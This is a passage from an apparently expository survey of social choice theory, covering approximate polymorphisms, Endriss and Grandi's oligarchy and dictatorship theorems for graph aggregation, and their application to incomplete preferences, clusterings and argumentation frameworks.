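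The proof fixes the votes on validity and averages over random votes on breach. If the court finds the contract valid, the chance that it finds the defendant liable must be about λ, the chance that it finds a breach. Otherwise the chance must be about 0. So the average of f on the liability votes is roughly λ times f on the validity votes. Filmus and colleagues show that any function that roughly satisfies this equation depends almost entirely on a bounded number of voters, and then solve the equation exactly for those voters.

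The next step was to replace "and" with any other function of the premises. In *Approximate polymorphisms* (2021), Chase and colleagues note that non-trivial exact rules exist only when the conclusion is a conjunction, a disjunction or a parity condition, with "trivial" meaning that a function is constant or copies or reverses one person's vote. Non-trivial approximate rules exist in at least one other case. Suppose the court votes on "valid", "breach" and "not liable", and uses the same rule for all three questions: if at most 60 percent of the judges say yes, the answer is yes only if Judges 1 and 2 both say yes, and if more than 60 percent do, the answer is yes if at least one of those two does.

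With random votes, about half of a large court accepts each premise and about three quarters accept "not liable". The court therefore almost always accepts a premise only if Judges 1 and 2 both do, and accepts "not liable" if either of them does. This is a consistent oligarchy of two with a default of "no". It is not close to any dictatorship, yet dictatorships are the only exact rules that use one function for all three questions. The level of support almost always shows which kind of question is being decided, so a rule can be formally neutral and still treat the questions differently in practice.

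*Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) avoids the problem by allowing a different function for each question. Its theorem covers every feasible set of yes-or-no answers and every distribution that gives each feasible string a positive probability, with voters drawing their strings independently from that distribution. For every ε there is a δ such that any independent rule that is inconsistent with probability at most δ is within ε of an always consistent one on each question. The value of δ depends on the feasible set but not on the number of voters.

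| Feasible set | How small δ must be |
|---|---|
| any set of yes-or-no answers | 1/δ may be a tower of exponentials that gets taller as ε shrinks |
| answers with a fixed parity | proportional to ε |
| sets that stay feasible when a "yes" becomes a "no" | 1/δ is exponential in a power of 1/ε |
| several positions, if the set is "flexible" | no explicit bound |

A set is flexible if, for each issue, it contains a string that stays feasible however one changes the position on that issue. The club's choice of two officers is not flexible, since changing the treasurer can always put the president in both offices. Alekseev and Filmus conjecture that the theorem holds without this condition. Filmus (2026) applies the theorem to sorting objects into categories in *Classification aggregation*.

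The proof is easiest to follow when two projects compete and at most one can win. There is always a bounded set of voters such that, once their votes are fixed, usually no other single voter has much influence on either project. By a result called "It Ain't Over Till It's Over", if a project's outcome is still uncertain at that point, it usually stays uncertain even after most of the other votes are known. So if both projects had a real chance, both would win with a probability that is not negligible. Contradictions are rarer than that, so one of the projects must have almost no chance. The proof turns that project's few remaining wins into losses, and does the same wherever some other voter still has too much influence. The resulting rule is always consistent.

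The theorem does not guarantee that a unanimous rule is close to an exact rule that is also unanimous. As Filmus points out, a group can follow its members when they all agree and give fixed answers otherwise. In a large group with random votes, this rule almost always returns the fixed answers, so it is close to a constant rule, which is not unanimous. Applying the theorem therefore requires knowing all the exact rules, including those that violate unanimity.

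An anonymous rule for ranking three alternatives cannot be close to a dictatorship. Suppose the rule agreed with voter 1 on a comparison in all but a share ε of random profiles. It would agree just as often with voter 2, by anonymity. The two voters disagree half of the time, and the rule must then disagree with one of them, so ε is at least 1/4. By Mossel's classification, an anonymous and independent rule that almost never produces a cycle must therefore almost always put the same alternative first or the same one last. Likewise, a large court with an anonymous and independent rule can make contradictions very rare only if it almost always rejects one particular premise or almost always accepts everything.

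These conclusions assume that voters' opinions are independent. Judges who hear the same evidence don't vote independently. Suppose the four feasible strings are equally likely to be true, and each judge has a 90 percent chance of finding the true one. In a large court, majority voting then almost always returns the true string, so contradictions are very rare. Yet all four outcomes occur, and the result differs from any given judge's opinion in about one case in ten. The theorem still applies within a single case, where majority voting is nearly constant because the evidence makes its outcome almost certain.

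## The two theorems on graph aggregation, 2012 to 2017

The theorems on judgments cover graphs too, because each possible edge is a yes-or-no question. But to apply them, one must find the minimally inconsistent sets of an agenda that grows quickly with the number of vertices. With five vertices, there are already 25 possible edges and more than 33 million graphs. Endriss and Grandi therefore looked for conditions that one can check directly from the definition of a graph property such as transitivity. They began with a workshop paper in 2012, found the general conditions in 2014, and published the full theory in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2017.

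### Properties that are easy to preserve

A single axiom, without independence, is enough for a rule to preserve some properties. A unanimous rule preserves reflexivity, because if everyone's graph is reflexive, everyone accepts every loop. A grounded rule preserves irreflexivity, because if nobody accepts any loop, neither does the group. A neutral rule preserves symmetry, because in symmetric graphs the edges (x, y) and (y, x) have the same supporters, so the group must accept both or neither.

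Whether a uniform quota rule preserves other properties depends on its quota. In 2012, Endriss and Grandi worked out which of these rules preserve them. The table gives the results for n people, at least three vertices and quotas from 1 to n.

| Property | Quotas that preserve it |
|---|---|
| reflexivity, irreflexivity, symmetry | all |
| completeness (an edge in at least one direction between any two vertices) | up to (n + 1)/2 |
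| transitivity | only n |
| seriality (every vertex has an outgoing edge) | only 1, if there are at least n vertices |
| connectedness (if x has edges to y and to z, there is an edge between y and z) | none |

Transitivity can fail whenever the quota q is less than n. Suppose q − 1 people accept (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z), one more accepts only (x, y), and another accepts only (y, z). The first two edges reach the quota, but (x, z) is one vote short. Seriality can fail whenever the quota is above one. If each person accepts a single edge from x, all to different vertices, no edge has more than one supporter, so x has no outgoing edge in the result.

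No quota rule preserves connectedness. For a quota q below n, suppose everyone accepts all the loops, q people accept (x, y), a different set of q people accept (x, z), and those in both sets also accept (y, z). Every individual graph is connected, but the collective graph contains (x, y) and (x, z) without any edge between y and z. When q is n, the two sets cannot differ, but the same failure occurs if everyone accepts (x, y) and (x, z), some people add (y, z), and the others add (z, y). The 2017 paper lists connectedness among the properties that majority voting preserves in odd groups, but the first profile is a counterexample.

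### An election at every vertex

Quota rules decide each edge separately, so they cannot take into account how the votes at a vertex are split. Endriss and Grandi introduced *successor-approval rules*, which hold an election at each vertex x among its possible successors, the vertices to which x might have an edge. Each person approves the successors that x has in their own graph, and a choice function turns these approvals into a set of winners, which may have several members or none.

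Suppose the vertices are x, y, z and w, and the first person submits (x, y) and (x, z), while the second submits only (x, z). At x, the vertex z has two approvals and y has one. If the vertices with the most approvals win, the collective graph contains only (x, z). No vertex wins at y, z or w, because only vertices that somebody approved can win. Other choice functions accept every successor with above-average support, or divide each person's vote equally among the successors they approve. Uniform quota rules are also of this type.

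The rule that elects the vertices with the most approvals preserves seriality, because there is always a winner if everyone approves somebody. It does not preserve transitivity, because if one person submits only (x, y) and another only (y, z), both edges win but (x, z) does not.

Most natural successor-approval rules other than the uniform quota rules violate independence, because added support for (x, z) can cause (x, y) to be rejected. But all successor-approval rules satisfy *independence of irrelevant sources*, under which the edges leaving x in the collective graph depend only on the edges leaving x in the individual graphs. The counterpart for incoming edges is *independence of irrelevant targets*. A rule that decides edge by edge satisfies both. The 2012 paper also stated the converse, that a rule satisfying both decides edge by edge, but Endriss and Grandi later withdrew this claim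 in *Errata*.

Conversely, if a rule is defined on all profiles and is independent of both sources and targets, its decision on an edge (x, y) depends only on who accepts that edge. Suppose the same people accept (x, y) in two profiles. Build a third profile in which the edges leaving x are as in the first, and the edges entering y are as in the second. This is possible because (x, y) is the only edge on both lists, and the two profiles agree on it. The decision on (x, y) is the same in the first and third profiles by independence of sources, and in the third and second by independence of targets, so it is the same in the first and second. The argument can fail if the rule is defined only for certain graphs, such as transitive ones, because the third profile may contain a graph that is not permitted.

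According to Endriss and Grandi, the anonymous, neutral rules that satisfy independence of irrelevant sources are exactly the successor-approval rules whose choice function treats all voters and all candidates alike. Neutrality needs a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in their paper. In the example, only the first person accepts (x, y), and it loses. If that person also accepts (w, y), that edge wins because it has no competitor at w, even though it has the same single supporter as (x, y). The statement is correct if neutrality compares only edges from the same vertex, or from two vertices at which each person approves the same successors.

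### Three kinds of graph property

The 2012 paper contained several separate impossibility results, including one for transitivity together with seriality. The proofs used only a few features of each property. In 2014, Endriss and Grandi's *Collective Rationality in Graph Aggregation* turned these features into three general conditions. Each condition concerns what must hold when certain other edges are present and certain others are absent. We call these requirements on the other edges the background.

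A property is **contagious** if, against a suitable background, one edge forces a neighbouring edge: "if e, then f". More exactly, at least one of these patterns must hold for all triples of distinct vertices x, y and z:

- (x, y) forces (y, z);
- (x, y) forces (z, x);
- (x, y) forces (x, z) against one background, and (z, y) against another.

The background must also leave a real choice, so there must be a permitted graph with both edges and another with neither.

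A property is **implicative** if, against some background, every graph with the property that contains edges e and f must also contain a third edge g. The background must also permit a graph with none of the three edges, one with only e, one with only f, one with e and g but not f, and one with all three.

A property is **disjunctive** if, against some background, every permitted graph contains at least one of two edges e and f. Some permitted graph must contain e but not f, and another must contain f but not e.

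Contagion must hold throughout the graph, but each of the other two conditions needs only one instance. For example, transitivity on a single triple of vertices makes a property implicative. The theorems below also need the edges e, f and g to each join two distinct vertices, although the definitions do not require this. Otherwise a property that constrains only loops would count as implicative.

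Transitivity is contagious by the third pattern, since (x, y) forces (x, z) when (y, z) is present and forces (z, y) when (z, x) is present. It is implicative with an empty background, because (x, y) and (y, z) together force (x, z), and all five of the required graphs are transitive. It is not disjunctive. Suppose some background required at least one of the edges e and f. By definition, there would be two transitive graphs fitting that background, one containing e but not f and the other containing f but not e. Their intersection is also transitive and fits the background, but it contains neither edge, which contradicts the requirement.

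Completeness is disjunctive, since it requires (x, y) or (y, x). It is neither contagious nor implicative, because adding an edge to a complete graph leaves it complete and so never forces us to add another.

The 2017 paper classifies twelve common properties in this way.

| Property | Definition | Contagious | Implicative | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reflexivity | every vertex has a loop | no | no | no |
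| irreflexivity | no vertex has a loop | no | no | no |
| symmetry | (x, y) implies (y, x) | no | no | no |
| antisymmetry | two different vertices never have edges in both directions | no | no | no |
| right Euclidean | (x, y) and (x, z) imply (y, z) | yes | yes | no |
| left Euclidean | (x, y) and (z, y) imply (z, x) | yes | yes | no |
| transitivity | (x, y) and (y, z) imply (x, z) | yes | yes | no |
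| negative transitivity | (x, y) implies (x, z) or (z, y) | yes | no | yes |
| connectedness | (x, y) and (x, z) imply (y, z) or (z, y) | yes | yes | yes |
| completeness | two different vertices have an edge in at least one direction | no | no | yes |
| nontriviality | there is at least one edge | no | no | yes |
| seriality | every vertex has an outgoing edge | no | no | yes |

If graphs must have several of these properties at once, the properties together can satisfy all three conditions even if none does so alone. One then has to check that the required graphs still exist, because a second property may exclude some of them.

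### A contagious property forces neutrality

For the rest of the argument, let the rule be unanimous, grounded and independent, and preserve the property in question. By independence, each edge has its own list of winning coalitions. Suppose e forces f against some background, and the coalition C wins for e. The members of C submit a permitted graph with both edges, and everyone else submits one with neither.

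By unanimity, the group accepts the background edges that everyone accepts, and by groundedness, it rejects those that nobody accepts. It accepts e because C wins for e. The collective graph has the property, so it must also contain f. Exactly the members of C support f, so C wins for f.

For transitivity, six such steps connect all the edges between three vertices.

| If C wins for | and everyone accepts | then C also wins for |
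|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | (z, x) | (z, y) |
| (z, y) | (y, x) | (z, x) |
| (z, x) | (y, z) | (y, x) |
| (y, x) | (x, z) | (y, z) |
| (y, z) | (x, y) | (x, z) |
| (x, z) | (z, y) | (x, y) |

In the first row, the members of C submit (z, x), (x, y) and (z, y), while everyone else submits only (z, x). With more vertices, the same steps on overlapping triples reach every edge. Endriss and Grandi also give a single profile for an edge (u, v) that shares no vertex with (x, y). Everyone submits (u, x) and (y, v), and only the members of C add (x, y) and the edges that follow, which include (u, v).

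The other two patterns of contagion also connect all the edges if there are at least four vertices. For example, the first leads from (x, y) to (y, z), (z, w), (w, y) and finally (y, x). With three vertices, it leads only from (x, y) to (y, z), (z, x) and back. Endriss and Grandi's proof reaches (y, x) by letting z and x be the same vertex, although the 2017 definition requires them to be distinct. This gap does not affect the properties in the table, because the Euclidean properties and connectedness also link edges with a common start or end, which provides the missing step.

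At least three vertices are necessary. If there are only two, x and y, and all graphs are reflexive, the group can let person 1 decide on (x, y) and person 2 on (y, x), and the result is always transitive.

Neutrality also extends only to edges between distinct vertices. Suppose a rule accepts a loop if anyone does, and any other edge only if everyone does. This rule is unanimous, grounded and independent. It also preserves transitivity. If the collective graph has edges in both directions between x and y, it must also have loops at x and y. It does, because everyone has both edges and therefore both loops. The rule treats all vertices alike, but it is not neutral because it treats loops differently from other edges.

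### An implicative property leads to an oligarchy

Neutrality means that one list of winning coalitions describes the rule on all edges between distinct vertices. To show that this list is a filter, we need three facts. The first is that the empty coalition does not win, which follows from groundedness.

Second, the overlap of two winning coalitions C and D also wins. The profile that proves this for transitivity is simpler than the one used for Arrow's theorem, because people don't have to rank all the alternatives.

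| Individuals | Edges accepted |
|---|---|
| in both C and D | (x, y), (y, z), (x, z) |
| in C only | (x, y) |
| in D only | (y, z) |
| in neither | none |

As in that proof, the group accepts (x, y) and (y, z) and must therefore accept (x, z), which only the members of both coalitions support. The same proof works for any other implicative property, with e, f and g in place of these three edges and a background that everyone respects.

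The third fact is that if C wins, so does any larger coalition D that contains C.

| Individuals | Edges accepted |
|---|---|
| in C | (x, y), (y, z), (x, z) |
| in D but not in C | (x, y), (x, z) |
| outside D | (x, y) |

The group accepts (x, y) by unanimity and (y, z) because C wins. It must therefore accept (x, z), whose supporters are exactly the members of D.

This last profile uses the graph that contains e and g but not f. The 2014 definition did not require such a graph, because that paper proved only the theorem about dictators, for which the third fact follows from the other conditions. No clustering has this form, since someone who puts x in the same cluster as y and as z must also put y and z together. In that case, the people in D but not in C can accept only g, and the people outside D none of the three edges. Then exactly the people in C support e and f, and exactly the people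 in D support g, so D wins. This variant also works for transitivity.

The winning coalitions form a filter, so a finite group has an oligarchy. The 2017 paper states the result as follows.

**Oligarchy Theorem.** Suppose a finite group aggregates graphs on at least three vertices, and let P be a contagious and implicative property. Then any unanimous, grounded and independent rule that is collectively rational with respect to P is an oligarchy on the edges between distinct vertices.

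Transitivity alone is enough for this conclusion, as is either Euclidean property. If everyone's graph must be reflexive, or if nobody's may have loops, unanimity and groundedness give the same loops as an oligarchy would, so the conclusion no longer has to be restricted to distinct vertices.

The condition that P is implicative cannot be left out. Negative transitivity is contagious but not implicative, and the union rule preserves it. If the union contains (x, y), somebody's graph does, and that graph also contains (x, z) or (z, y), so the union does too. With two or more people, the union rule is not an oligarchy, since any one person can get an edge accepted.

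Contagion is needed only to prove neutrality. Endriss and Grandi note that it is unnecessary if neutrality is assumed as an axiom. A unanimous, grounded, independent and neutral rule is an oligarchy if it preserves any implicative property, even transitivity on a single triple of vertices.

### A disjunctive property leaves a dictator

If P is also disjunctive, then either C or its complement wins for any coalition C. When the members of C submit a permitted graph that contains e but not f, and everyone else submits one that contains f but not e, the collective graph must contain at least one of these edges. If P is completeness, for example, C accepts (x, y) and everyone else accepts (y, x).

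The filter is therefore an ultrafilter, and the oligarchy shrinks to one person.

**Dictatorship Theorem.** Suppose a finite group aggregates graphs on at least three vertices, and let P be a contagious, implicative and disjunctive graph property. Then any unanimous, grounded and independent rule that is collectively rational with respect to P is a dictatorship on the edges between distinct vertices.

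Arrow's theorem follows because transitivity is contagious and implicative, and completeness is disjunctive. But the proof needs less than completeness, and in 2012 Endriss and Grandi showed that seriality can take its place. Suppose C accepts (x, y), everyone else accepts (x, z), and nobody accepts any other edge from x. Seriality requires the group to accept an edge from x, and groundedness allows only these two. Nontriviality would also work in place of seriality.

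Connectedness satisfies all three conditions by itself. If there is an edge from x to z but none from z to y, then (x, y) forces (y, z), which makes connectedness contagious. If there is no edge from y to z, then (x, y) and (x, z) force (z, y), which makes it implicative. If (x, y) and (x, z) are both present, the graph must contain (y, z) or (z, y). Connectedness therefore allows only dictatorships, and the failure of all uniform quotas in the first table is a special case of this result.

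Connectedness also shows that, although the Oligarchy Theorem implies that rules of a certain kind must be oligarchies, an oligarchy need not preserve the property the theorem is applied to. Suppose two people's graphs both have edges from x to y and from x to z, and one also contains (y, z) while the other contains (z, y). With all the loops added, both graphs are connected. Their intersection has no edge between y and z, so the oligarchy of these two people does not preserve connectedness.

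An oligarchy always preserves a property if the intersection of graphs with the property also has it, as is the case for transitivity and the Euclidean properties. Disjunctive properties don't meet this condition, because the intersection of a graph that contains e but not f and a graph that contains f but not e contains neither. The converse of the Dictatorship Theorem holds for every property, because a dictatorship returns one person's graph.

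### What remains for an anonymous group

An oligarchy is anonymous only if it includes everyone. So if a group wants to treat its members alike, decide edge by edge, respect unanimous acceptance and rejection, and preserve transitivity, it must accept an edge between distinct vertices exactly when every member's graph contains it. The quota results from 2012 already showed this for uniform quota rules. The Oligarchy Theorem extends it to all anonymous rules that meet the other conditions, including those that treat edges differently or violate monotonicity.

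Loops may still follow a rule of their own, as in the example where one supporter was enough. If all the graphs are reflexive, or all are irreflexive, the loops are fixed too, and the collective graph is exactly the intersection.

The intersection rule is also neutral and monotonic, so the group does not have to choose between these axioms. But if one person submits the empty graph, which is transitive, the collective graph is empty whatever the others submit. A group that combines graphs may find a sparse result acceptable, since a missing edge often leaves no question undecided, whereas a court must settle liability. In large groups, though, the intersection rule is likely to discard almost all the information in the individual graphs.

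If the property is also disjunctive, no anonymous rule remains for a group of two or more. Quotas below n preserve some disjunctive properties, such as completeness, but not together with transitivity.

### Comparison with the theorems on judgments

When graphs are written as strings of 1s and 0s, groundedness means that the collective string has a 0 wherever every individual string does. Endriss and Grandi conjecture that one can derive the Dictatorship Theorem from Dokow and Holzman's theorem by showing that the three conditions make the feasible set totally blocked and not affine. They expect the derivation to be at least as complicated as their own proof.

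For edges between distinct vertices, it turns out to be quite short, because each condition supplies conditional entailments of a certain kind.

| Condition | Entailments it supplies |
|---|---|
| contagious | chains from every "yes" to every other "yes", and from every "no" to every other "no" |
| implicative | a step from a "yes" to a "no" |
| disjunctive | a step from a "no" to a "yes" |

For an implicative property, "e", "f" and "not g" are together inconsistent with the background. Dropping any one of the three restores consistency, because the definition guarantees a graph that satisfies the rest. Every minimally inconsistent subset therefore contains all three, and "e" conditionally entails "not f". Negating both e and f also restores consistency, because the definition guarantees a graph with none of the three edges. This is the even-number condition that rules out affine sets. The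 other two rows follow in the same way. Chains of conditional entailments then connect every answer about an edge between distinct vertices to every other such answer, and the proof of the dictatorship theorem for judgments applies to these edges without change. Loops may be part of the background, but everyone agrees on them in the profiles that the proof uses.

The translation also explains why transitivity allows oligarchies. Transitivity supplies the first two kinds of entailment but not the third, so no chain leads from a "no" to a "yes". The intersection rule gives consistent results here, as it does in the similar case of the court with a fixed law. With negative transitivity, no chain leads from a "yes" to a "no", so the union rule preserves it.

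Endriss and Grandi's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. One counterexample to necessity is the requirement that each person submit a graph with exactly one edge, which joins two different vertices. A "yes" to one edge implies a "no" to every other, and if all edges but one get a "no", the last must get a "yes". The agenda is totally blocked, and it is not affine, because adding three different one-edge graphs modulo 2 gives a graph with three edges. Therefore only dictatorships are unanimous, grounded and independent. But the property of having exactly one such edge is neither contagious nor implicative, since both conditions require a permitted graph with at least two edges.

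For groups of three or more, Dokow and Holzman's condition determines exactly when only full dictatorships remain, and it applies to every graph property. Endriss and Grandi deliberately gave up this precision for conditions that are easier to apply. To use them, one rewrites a graph property's definition in the form "if e, then f", "if e and f, then g" or "e or f", and checks that a few small graphs are permitted. In their proof, contagion makes the same coalitions win for every edge, an implication turns these coalitions into a filter, and a disjunction reduces the oligarchs to one. Endriss and Grandi leave open which types of graph, described in such terms, make aggregation impossible.

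## What the graph theorems say about rankings, clusterings and arguments

Endriss and Grandi apply their two theorems to several kinds of graph. They call a rule *Arrovian* if it is unanimous, grounded and independent. Incomplete preferences, plausibility orders and clusterings are all transitive, so every Arrovian rule for them is an oligarchy. If the graphs must also meet a disjunctive requirement, the rule is usually a dictatorship.

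### Incomplete preferences

A *preorder* is a reflexive and transitive relation. It can leave some alternatives uncompared, as when someone choosing among hundreds of flats knows that x is better than y but not how z compares with either. For preorders over three or more alternatives, the Arrovian rules are exactly the oligarchies. Every Arrovian rule is an oligarchy by the Oligarchy Theorem, with the loops fixed by reflexivity, and every oligarchy is Arrovian because the intersection of preorders is a preorder.

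If the members of an oligarchy disagree, the collective ranking may leave every pair of alternatives incomparable. Pini and colleagues (2009) therefore required the ranking to have an alternative at least as good as all the others, or one at least as bad as all the others. This is stronger than requiring an alternative that nothing beats, which every finite preorder has. Under this requirement, only dictatorships remain, a result Endriss and Grandi derive from the Dictatorship Theorem.

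Suppose there are three alternatives and everyone puts x above y. The members of C also put x above z, everyone else puts z above y, and nobody makes any other comparison. Then x is the best alternative in each order from C, and y is the worst in each of the others. The group must accept "x above z" or "z above y", because otherwise z is unconnected to x and y, and no alternative is best or worst. So either C or its complement gets its comparison accepted, which an oligarchy of several people cannot guarantee. The other steps in the proof of Arrow's theorem still work because they use only profiles of full rankings, which always have a best and a worst alternative.

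Endriss and Grandi point out that the choice of requirement hardly matters, as long as it excludes the order that compares nothing. This is the nontriviality requirement that the graph have at least one edge, except that the edge must join two different alternatives. Loops don't count because every preorder has one at each alternative.

### Plausibility orders

Preorders also appear in research on default reasoning. In a standard example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, and Quakers are usually pacifists, but he was also a Republican, and Republicans usually are not. One can represent each pattern of inference as a preorder that ranks possible states of belief by plausibility. Combining the patterns then means aggregating the preorders.

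Doyle and Wellman (1991) used this model to explain why attempts to unify such patterns in one logic had failed. They thought it unreasonable to require complete orders, so they replaced completeness with a condition on the rule called conflict resolution, which requires the group to rank x and y, in one direction or the other, if at least one source does. They concluded that every Arrovian rule that meets this condition is a dictatorship.

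Endriss and Grandi's version reaches an even stronger conclusion, that no rule meets the conditions in a group of two or more. If the dictator has no view on x and y but somebody else ranks them, the conditions require the group to rank them, and a rule that copies the dictator leaves them unranked.

Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann (2003) found usable rules for merging beliefs by replacing completeness with negative transitivity and weakening independence. They considered both changes important. Negative transitivity means that if x is at least as plausible as y, then for any z, either x is at least as plausible as z or z is at least as plausible as y.

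Endriss and Grandi object that the first change achieves nothing, since negative transitivity is disjunctive and so still leaves only dictatorships. The objection is stronger if the orders are reflexive, as they assume. Applying negative transitivity to the loop (x, x) then shows that every z is comparable with x, so the order is complete and Arrow's theorem applies directly. Avoiding dictatorship must therefore depend on the weakened independence axiom, which may be violated wherever respecting it would produce what Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann call a conflict.

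### Clusterings

A clustering divides items into groups. As a graph, it has an edge between any two items in the same group, so it is an equivalence relation (reflexive, symmetric and transitive). *Consensus clustering* combines several clusterings of the same items, such as those that different algorithms produce from one set of medical records.

Mirkin (1975) seems to have been the first to use axioms to study how to combine several clusterings of the same items. Fishburn and Rubinstein reached a similar result in *Aggregation of Equivalence Relations* (1986), where each of several criteria sorts the items into classes. With three or more items, every Arrovian rule is an oligarchy, so two items share a cluster exactly when all the oligarchs put them together. If one algorithm returns {a, b, c} and {d}, and another returns {a, b} and {c, d}, an oligarchy made up of both returns {a, b}, {c}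 and {d}. Adding an oligarch either splits clusters further or leaves them unchanged.

Intersecting clusterings is what a group wants when its members are pooling information. Suppose the items are possible situations, and each person's clustering groups the situations that person cannot tell apart. One witness saw the colour of a car and another saw how many people were in it. The intersection of their clusterings separates any two situations that at least one of them can distinguish, so it describes what they would know together. For this purpose, the ideal clustering puts every item on its own, because that represents complete information.

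A clustering that puts every item in its own cluster is useless in data analysis, so one might exclude it from both the inputs and the outcome. Endriss and Grandi concluded in a 2016 preprint that only dictatorships then remain for three or more items, and they kept that claim in the manuscript that went to press in January 2017. The result holds for four or more items but fails for three.

With three items a, b and c, four clusterings remain. We can write each as three digits that show whether a and b, a and c, and b and c are together (1) or apart (0), which gives 100, 010, 001 and 111. These are the strings with an odd number of 1s, the same ones the witnesses could submit in the Ann and Bob example. They form an affine set, so the parity rule always returns one of them when the number of voters is odd.

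| | a and b? | a and c? | b and c? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | yes | no | no | {a, b}, {c} |
| Algorithm 2 | no | yes | no | {a, c}, {b} |
| Algorithm 3 | yes | yes | yes | {a, b, c} |
| Intersection | no | no | no | all separate, excluded |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | not transitive |
| Parity rule | no | no | yes | {b, c}, {a} |

As in the example of the witnesses, the parity rule is anonymous, neutral, independent and, with an odd number of voters, unanimous. It is also grounded, because zero is even, so it satisfies every axiom in the theorem without being a dictatorship. The proof breaks down because an implicative property must permit a graph with none of the three edges, which with three items is the excluded clustering.

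But the parity rule is not monotonic. Requiring monotonicity leaves only dictatorships for three items as well, because the four clusterings form a totally blocked agenda.

A fourth item, d, removes the exception. Suppose three algorithms each join just one pair, respectively a and b, b and c, and c and d. The parity rule accepts all three pairs but not a and c, so the result is not transitive. The permitted clusterings are therefore not affine. They are also totally blocked:

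- "a and b together" leads to "a and c together" if b and c are together, and to "b and c apart" if a and c are apart;
- "a and b apart" leads to "c and d together" if all the other pairs are apart, because some pair must be together.

Steps like these connect every answer about a pair to every other answer, and the same argument works for any larger number of items. Dokow and Holzman's theorem then implies that only dictatorships are unanimous, grounded and independent. So Endriss and Grandi's conclusion that no useful consensus method can decide each pair separately holds for any realistic set of data.

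### Attacks between arguments

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed representing a debate as a graph whose vertices are arguments and whose edges are attacks. Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, give the example of a murder case with three arguments: the suspect is presumed innocent, evidence places the suspect at the crime scene, and other evidence places the suspect at a party. The scene argument attacks the innocence argument, and the scene and party arguments attack each other. One can consistently accept the party and innocence arguments, accept only the scene argument, or leave all three undecided.

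This ambiguity comes from the cycle between the scene and party arguments. In an acyclic graph, one can accept all arguments without attackers, reject those that an accepted argument attacks, accept those whose attackers are all rejected, and repeat the last two steps until every argument has a status.

Tohmé, Bodanza and Simari (2008) asked which rules keep a collective attack relation acyclic when every individual one is. Deleting an attack never creates a cycle, so acyclicity is not contagious, implicative or disjunctive. The two general theorems therefore do not apply, and the possible rules are not limited to oligarchies. A rule preserves acyclicity if one person has a veto over every attack, because the collective graph is then part of that person's acyclic graph. Tohmé and colleagues call a group of people with such vetoes a *collegium*. Unlike oligarchs, its members may be unable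 to get an attack accepted even when they all agree. For example, an attack might need both the chair's support and a majority.

Excluding cycles does not always require a veto. With m arguments and n people, any uniform quota above n(1 − 1/m) excludes all cycles, by the same counting argument as for supermajority voting on rankings. Five detectives who consider three arguments can use a quota of four, which gives nobody a veto.

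But if there are at least as many arguments as people, every Arrovian rule that treats all attacks alike and preserves acyclicity gives somebody a veto. If nobody had a veto, each person would be left out of some winning coalition. In a cycle with one edge for each person, each edge could then be accepted by exactly the members of a winning coalition that excludes that person. Everyone would reject at least one edge of the cycle and so submit an acyclic graph, but the group would accept the whole cycle. Most debates among a few people have enough arguments for this to apply.

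Acyclicity is also stricter than necessary. Dunne, Marquis and Wooldridge (2012) considered *decisive* frameworks, which leave no ambiguity about which arguments to accept. Every acyclic framework is decisive, but some decisive frameworks contain cycles. Suppose the detectives add an argument that the clock on a security camera was wrong, and it attacks the scene argument. The party argument and the presumption of innocence then both stand, although the scene and party arguments still attack each other.

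Even the intersection rule can destroy decisiveness. If one detective thinks the faulty clock undermines the scene evidence and another thinks it undermines the party evidence, each has a clear answer. They agree only that the scene and party arguments attack each other and that the scene argument attacks innocence. The intersection keeps only these attacks, so the result is ambiguous again.

### Which arguments survive aggregation

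People who disagree about the attacks may still agree on which arguments to accept. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another, and *admissible* if it also attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set not contained in any larger admissible set. A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

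Chen (2021), in *Collective Argumentation*, reports earlier results with Endriss on whether the collective framework preserves one of these properties when a set has it in every individual's framework. The union rule preserves stable extensions. If nobody accepts an attack inside the set, the union contains none, and if even one person accepts an attack from the set on an outside argument, the union contains that attack. Among the rules considered, only dictatorships preserve preferred extensions.

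Preserving the acceptance of a single argument is harder. Suppose two people agree that argument D attacks argument E, but one thinks that A attacks D and the other thinks that B does. Both accept E, but the intersection keeps only the attack on E, so E is rejected. The union rule can fail too. Suppose one person thinks that A attacks D and D attacks E, and another thinks only that B attacks A. Both accept E, but in the union B defeats A, so D survives and defeats E.

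Chen's paper adds a second relation, in which one argument supports another. Everyone agrees on the attacks but not on the supports. If A supports B and B attacks C, or A attacks B and B supports C, then A also counts as attacking C. In either case, a chain of supports can replace the single support.

| | A supports B? | B supports C? | C supports D? | Does A conflict with E? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
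| Person 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Person 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Person 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The intersection rule avoids this problem because removing supports can only remove indirect attacks. Chen shows that it preserves conflict-freeness and admissibility. It also preserves an argument's acceptability, meaning its membership in at least one preferred extension. If someone's preferred extension contains the argument, that set remains admissible when the group accepts fewer supports, so some collective preferred extension includes the whole set. The reasoning about A, B and D no longer applies, because everyone agrees on the attacks and therefore on which arguments defend which.

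Chen proves that, with five or more arguments, every Arrovian and neutral rule that preserves preferred extensions is again a dictatorship. One part of the proof uses the requirement that a preferred extension cannot be enlarged. Suppose B attacks C and D, both of which attack E. If A supports neither C nor D, then {A, B} is not preferred, because one can add E, which B defends. If A supports C or D, then A attacks E indirectly, and {A, B} is preferred. When the members of a coalition accept only the first support and everyone else accepts only the second, the group must accept at least one of them to keep {A, B} preferred, so the coalition or its complement wins.

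The other part uses the chain in the table, with extra attacks that make {A, E} a preferred extension whenever at least one link is missing. Let one winning coalition accept the first link, another accept the second, and everyone outside their overlap accept the third. Nobody accepts all three links, so the group must reject the third. This means the people who accept the third link are not a winning coalition, so their complement, the overlap, is one. The winning coalitions therefore form an ultrafilter.

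Chen obtains the same result for stable extensions. Disagreements about supports differ from disagreements about attacks because extra supports can create conflicts inside the set, while missing supports can leave an outside argument unchallenged. So neither the union nor the intersection is safe.

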